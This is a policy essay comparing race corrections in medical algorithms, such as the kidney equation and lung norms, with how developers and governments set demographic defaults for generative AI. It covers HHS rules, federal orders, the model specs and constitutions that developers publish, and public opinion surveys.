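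The letter uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital that keeps it must try to ensure that patients recorded as Black don't lose referrals or places on the transplant list that they would have qualified for as "non-Black." This standard compares what the same patient would qualify for under each label, regardless of which result is more accurate. For Black participants in the kidney collaboration's test, the "non-Black" result was less accurate than the race-adjusted one. A civil rights office can reasonably care more about access to transplants than about the typical error, but a hospital could meet this standard by relying on the less accurate result. Switching to the 2021 equation, which HHS also suggests, is simpler and avoids the worst of the error.

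HHS also writes that the race-adjusted equation has been shown to reduce referrals to kidney specialists. At Stanford, however, referrals barely changed after the adjustment was removed.

The rule's larger weakness is that the duty to look for risky tools covers only those with an input that measures a protected trait. HHS includes the pulse oximeter as an example even though it has no such input, which suggests that the department read the rule more broadly than its wording. AI widens this gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that some models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although people can see no sign of it in the image. Such a model could treat groups differently without any race field for a compliance officer to find. The general ban would still apply, but somebody would have to notice the harm first.

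### Where the rule stands in late 2026

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the void provisions, which don't include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against race discrimination, and there is no known later change to the section on decision tools.

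The rule's enforcement is less certain than its wording. As the compliance date approached in 2025, the American College of Radiology warned its members in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that HHS's intentions had become unclear, because the department had new priorities, had reorganized and had removed several compliance resources from its website.

Another change may limit the rule without amending it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination in programs that receive federal money. For decades, federal agencies read it to cover disparate impact, where a policy harms one racial group more than others even if nobody intended it. The Department of Justice (2025) abandoned that reading in December 2025, and HHS followed in July 2026. HHS argued that the old provisions pushed hospitals toward racial balancing to avoid trouble with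 regulators. It will still treat statistical gaps as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) adds that HHS issued the rule without asking for public comment, and that the change applies only to Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law. When the Justice Department made its change, a National Health Law Program lawyer objected in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that policies can look "neutral on paper" and still cause harm.

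Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so lawyers will probably dispute how far the change carries over. The answer matters most for tools that don't use race. An equation with a race coefficient openly treats patients differently by race, so a complaint about it doesn't have to rely on disparate impact. A complaint about the program that estimated patients' needs from their past use of care probably would, because the program didn't use race. Federal pressure is therefore now strongest on adjustments visible in a formula and weakest on unadjusted tools that make more errors for one group. The research on pulse oximeters and past use of care suggests that these priorities are wrong, because harmful tools may contain no adjustment.

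HHS also deleted a provision that had let programs consider race to reach groups they were serving poorly. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said that HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic." The waiting-time credit requires hospitals to sort candidates by race, but only to reverse a multiplier that laboratories had applied by race. Under a general rule against sorting by race, it would be hard to distinguish this correction from sorting to satisfy a statistic.

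### What patients and the public want

The American Thoracic Society has acknowledged that patients and the public had little part in the debate over race in medical equations, and two recent surveys suggest that many of them would have disagreed with the outcome. The surveys are *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) and *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026).

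| | American survey | Multinational survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,750 adults | 994 adults in 43 countries |
| Date | September 2024 | January 2026 |
| Sample | Online panel, weighted to match US adults | Online volunteers, in roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups |
| Support for using race | 79.8% wanted doctors to use all available information, including race | 75.3% were comfortable with race as a predictor |
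| If the doctor explains why | 8.3% uncomfortable | 87.9% comfortable |
| Firm opposition | 22.0% agreed that there were no circumstances in which a doctor should use their race | 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race |

The 79.8% figure probably overstates enthusiasm for race corrections, because the alternative was to leave race out, and few people want a doctor to ignore available information. Only about half of respondents disagreed with the blunter statement about "no circumstances," and more than a quarter took neither side. People who want doctors to use race presumably assume that it improves the answer, but for some equations it doesn't.

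In the American survey, 30.4% of Hispanic and 28.8% of Black respondents wanted race left out, compared with about 17% of white and Asian respondents. But most people in every group wanted race used. The multinational survey found similar views across groups and among people who had experienced racism in health care.

Neither sample represents all patients. The American one included only internet users who understood English well and had joined a survey panel. The multinational one had a median age of 32, and its equal quotas make it better suited to estimating each group's views than any country's. People who are ill may also answer hypothetical questions differently. The surveys aren't fully independent, because James Diao and Emma Pierson worked on both.

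Respondents were less comfortable with postal codes, a common substitute for race, than with race itself. In the multinational survey, 47.1% accepted postal codes as a predictor. In the American survey, 22.3% were uncomfortable with ZIP codes and 39.3% with income, compared with 8.8% for race. Developers who expect to gain trust by replacing race with a measure of neighborhood poverty may lose it instead.

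Between 22.1% and 42.9% of the multinational respondents, depending on the tool, did not feel well represented by the groups in existing equations. This is a problem for defenders of race-specific equations, because someone can accept the use of race and still not fit any of the categories. The lung norms also have a problem with racial categories. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that in the data behind both the old and new norms, researchers at some sites assigned the same race to every participant.

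Specialists disagree with the public about lung tests. In the multinational survey, 40.0% of respondents preferred the race-specific norm and 28.2% the race-averaged one. In another survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific norm and 64% the race-averaged one. The specialists know the evidence better, but they may have been repeating their own society's advice, and the sample was small.

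Both surveys found that an explanation makes people more willing to accept the use of race. In the American survey, discomfort was 8.3% when doctors discussed how and why they used race and 31.3% when doctors used race without asking. Yet only 8.6% of respondents remembered a doctor telling them that race had affected a decision. Similarly, 46% of the 3,488 American adults in a June 2026 Pew survey were unsure whether AI had been used in their care, and 63% wanted more say over its use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*.

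Diao and colleagues caution that preferences alone can't settle whether to include race, because accuracy, equity and outcomes also matter. But the results support telling patients when race changes a number, which a laboratory could do by adding one line to a report.

### Defaults that developers write

Generative AI has no equivalent of the kidney task force. The developer sets a model's defaults through training and hidden instructions. A business that builds a product on the model, such as a recruitment service, can add its own instructions, and the user then types a request. The developer also decides whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

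Some developers now publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. The early 2025 version included rules to "uphold fairness" and "assume an objective point of view," as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The objectivity rule was a user-level default, so users could ask for something else. The fairness rule sat above that level. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI gives fairness as a reason for publishing the Spec, arguing that people can't challenge unfair treatment by an AI system unless they know what produced it.

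Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it in training to create examples and rank the model's answers. The constitution relies more on principles than on fixed rules. Anthropic includes equal and fair treatment among the values it wants Claude to weigh, and lets businesses and users adjust many defaults within limits it sets. One employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of the text, according to the preface that Currier reproduces, and several Claude models contributed.

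The legal scholar Yuval Shany considers Claude's constitution a meaningful step toward transparency in a field where secrecy is normal, though he thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes him as saying that it reveals things a company might prefer not to discuss, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take priority over those of users. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document doesn't establish who must approve changes to it. The essay accepts that Anthropic shouldn't make it hard to amend yet, because circumstances will change quickly. That fairly supports frequent revision, but a company can revise a document often and still name the people who approve the changes. The transplant network changed its kidney rules twice in six months,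 each time through a policy that hospitals and patients could read.

Principles this broad don't settle the hard cases. A developer could cite fairness to justify drawing equal numbers of male and female nurses, or objectivity to justify matching the gender ratio of nurses in the American workforce. The public needs to know the target distribution, or at least see some worked examples, to hold a company to its rule. The kidney equation was easier to challenge because its rule was a number, 1.159, that anyone could look up.

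A published document also can't show what a business customer adds to the prompt. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, ordinary details about the employer brought back racial gaps. The job applicant sees neither the developer's rules nor the employer's prompt. Someone who generates an image can at least see what the system chose.

### Governments as customers and regulators

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral and not favor dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. One reason the order gives is that a model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, an obvious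 reference to the Gemini affair.

The order applies only to federal purchases, though a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer. An important exception allows developers to build in a partisan judgment if the user asked for it or can readily see it. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as their specifications, evaluations or system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request).

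In its December 2025 guidance memo, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts, obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, and give users a way to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Paperwork is thus a large part of compliance. This is modest compared with the order's rhetoric, but it may be more useful, because an agency can more easily check whether a vendor handed over a document than whether a model is neutral.

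The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for bias. This requirement phases in over several years. The Act also makes an exception that allows developers to process sensitive data such as race, under strict safeguards, to find and correct that bias. They need this exception because they can't find out whether a system makes more errors for some racial groups without knowing people's race.

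American states have set their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, even if the effect is unintended, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer in Illinois can therefore be liable for disparate impact even as federal agencies drop it under Title VI. The law protects everyone, so an employer could also break it by using a chatbot that favors Black applicants over white ones.

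In another order, from December 2025, the president attacked state laws of this kind, arguing that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid different effects on different groups. The concern has some basis, because when Wang and colleagues told models to be unbiased, the models answered some factual questions incorrectly. But Colorado's law covered decisions such as hiring and lending, in which a model seldom has to state a fact about a group, so this evidence doesn't easily apply to them.

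### Whether anyone can require neutrality

Supporters of a neutrality rule have a strong case on questions of fact. A government that buys a tool can require the tool to draw the Founding Fathers as they were and to state correctly who must register for the draft. Enforcing this takes a historical record or the text of a law, not a theory of fairness. Supporters can also argue that hidden instructions deserve more suspicion than visible ones, because users can't correct a judgment they don't know about. The order's exception for judgments that users can see fits this view.

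Critics reply that the order isn't neutral, since it labels one side's ideas as dogma and doesn't mention the other's. A vendor that wants to keep a federal contract may avoid anything that looks like diversity, including true statements about discrimination. Confirming this prediction would require testing models before and after the order. HHS made the same argument about disparate impact when it claimed that fear of enforcement had pushed hospitals toward racial balancing. If vague liability can distort hospitals' behavior in that direction, it can also distort vendors' behavior in the opposite one.

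The idea of a neutral model fails for open requests. No inspector could say whether a neutral model asked for "a human being" should draw a man or a woman. An agency might decide that matching the workforce is neutral and that equal shares are ideological. That target would be defensible, but the agency would still be choosing it, and someone would have to pick which country's workforce to match, and in which year.

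Truthfulness can also conflict with treating everyone alike. For a kidney equation that uses only creatinine, a rule that puts accuracy first would favor a smaller race coefficient, while a rule against sorting by race would favor none. The federal government now promotes truthfulness in its AI purchases and equal treatment in its civil rights enforcement. Medicine got around the conflict by finding a better test, cystatin C, which no procurement rule could have supplied.

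A government can require companies to state which adjustment they make and when. A disclosure rule works whether companies aim for equal shares, match the real workforce or have no target, and it doesn't depend on who holds office. Developers may reveal as little as the rule permits, and few users will read what they disclose. But researchers and journalists would, and they found most of the faults described so far.

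### Evidence, appeal and repair

The two fields differ most in what happens after somebody gets an adjustment wrong.

| | Medicine | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published basis for a rule | Equations, error figures and policy reports | General principles; seldom a target distribution |
| Telling the person affected | Usually nothing, except for the transplant letters | A public document about intended behavior, with no notice for each result |
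| Way to object | A hospital's request to the network, a federal complaint or a lawsuit | Retyping the request or sending feedback to the company |
| Making up for past errors | Waiting time returned to 21,119 candidates | None comparable |
| Checking the effects of a change | Outside researchers with patient records | Mostly the company's own tests |

Medicine's record is patchier than it looks in the left-hand column. The transplant network's waiting-time credit repaired the harm from one equation, for one purpose, and its first national evaluation came more than three years after the policy took effect. Nobody has gone back to patients whose lung disease went undiagnosed under the race-specific norm, or to women who scheduled a cesarean because a calculator lowered their estimated chances of a vaginal birth. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*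 reports that some organizations replying to a federal request for views still wanted basic information on which algorithms were in use and whether they included race.

Medicine did have records, so a hospital could pull an old laboratory report, remove the multiplier and work out the exact day a patient should have started accruing waiting time. An employer that used a chatbot to screen resumes in 2025 could in principle do the same if it saved each prompt, the model version and the decision. If a later test found that the version favored one group, the employer could look again at the people it had turned away. Without those records, a rejected applicant has no evidence for an appeal. The model's explanation won't help, since the explanations in the hiring experiments never mentioned race or gender.

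For pictures, repair hardly makes sense, because Google could stop Gemini from drawing people and later release a different model, but it could not identify anyone who had lost something measurable. The useful safeguard is a check before and after each change. Companies run such checks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed the rules much better in early 2025 than its best system had the previous May, but still had room to improve. That test measures whether a model follows the company's rules. It can't show whether a rule is good, just as checking a laboratory's arithmetic could not have shown a problem with the race coefficient.

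Outsiders could test the rules if developers told them when a default changed. Kidney researchers could compare referrals before and after December 1, 2021, because Stanford knew the day it switched equations. Alvero and colleagues had no such dates for the image generators they compared. A dated public log of changes to demographic defaults would let researchers make the same before-and-after comparison for image generators, and a company could publish one without revealing how its model works.
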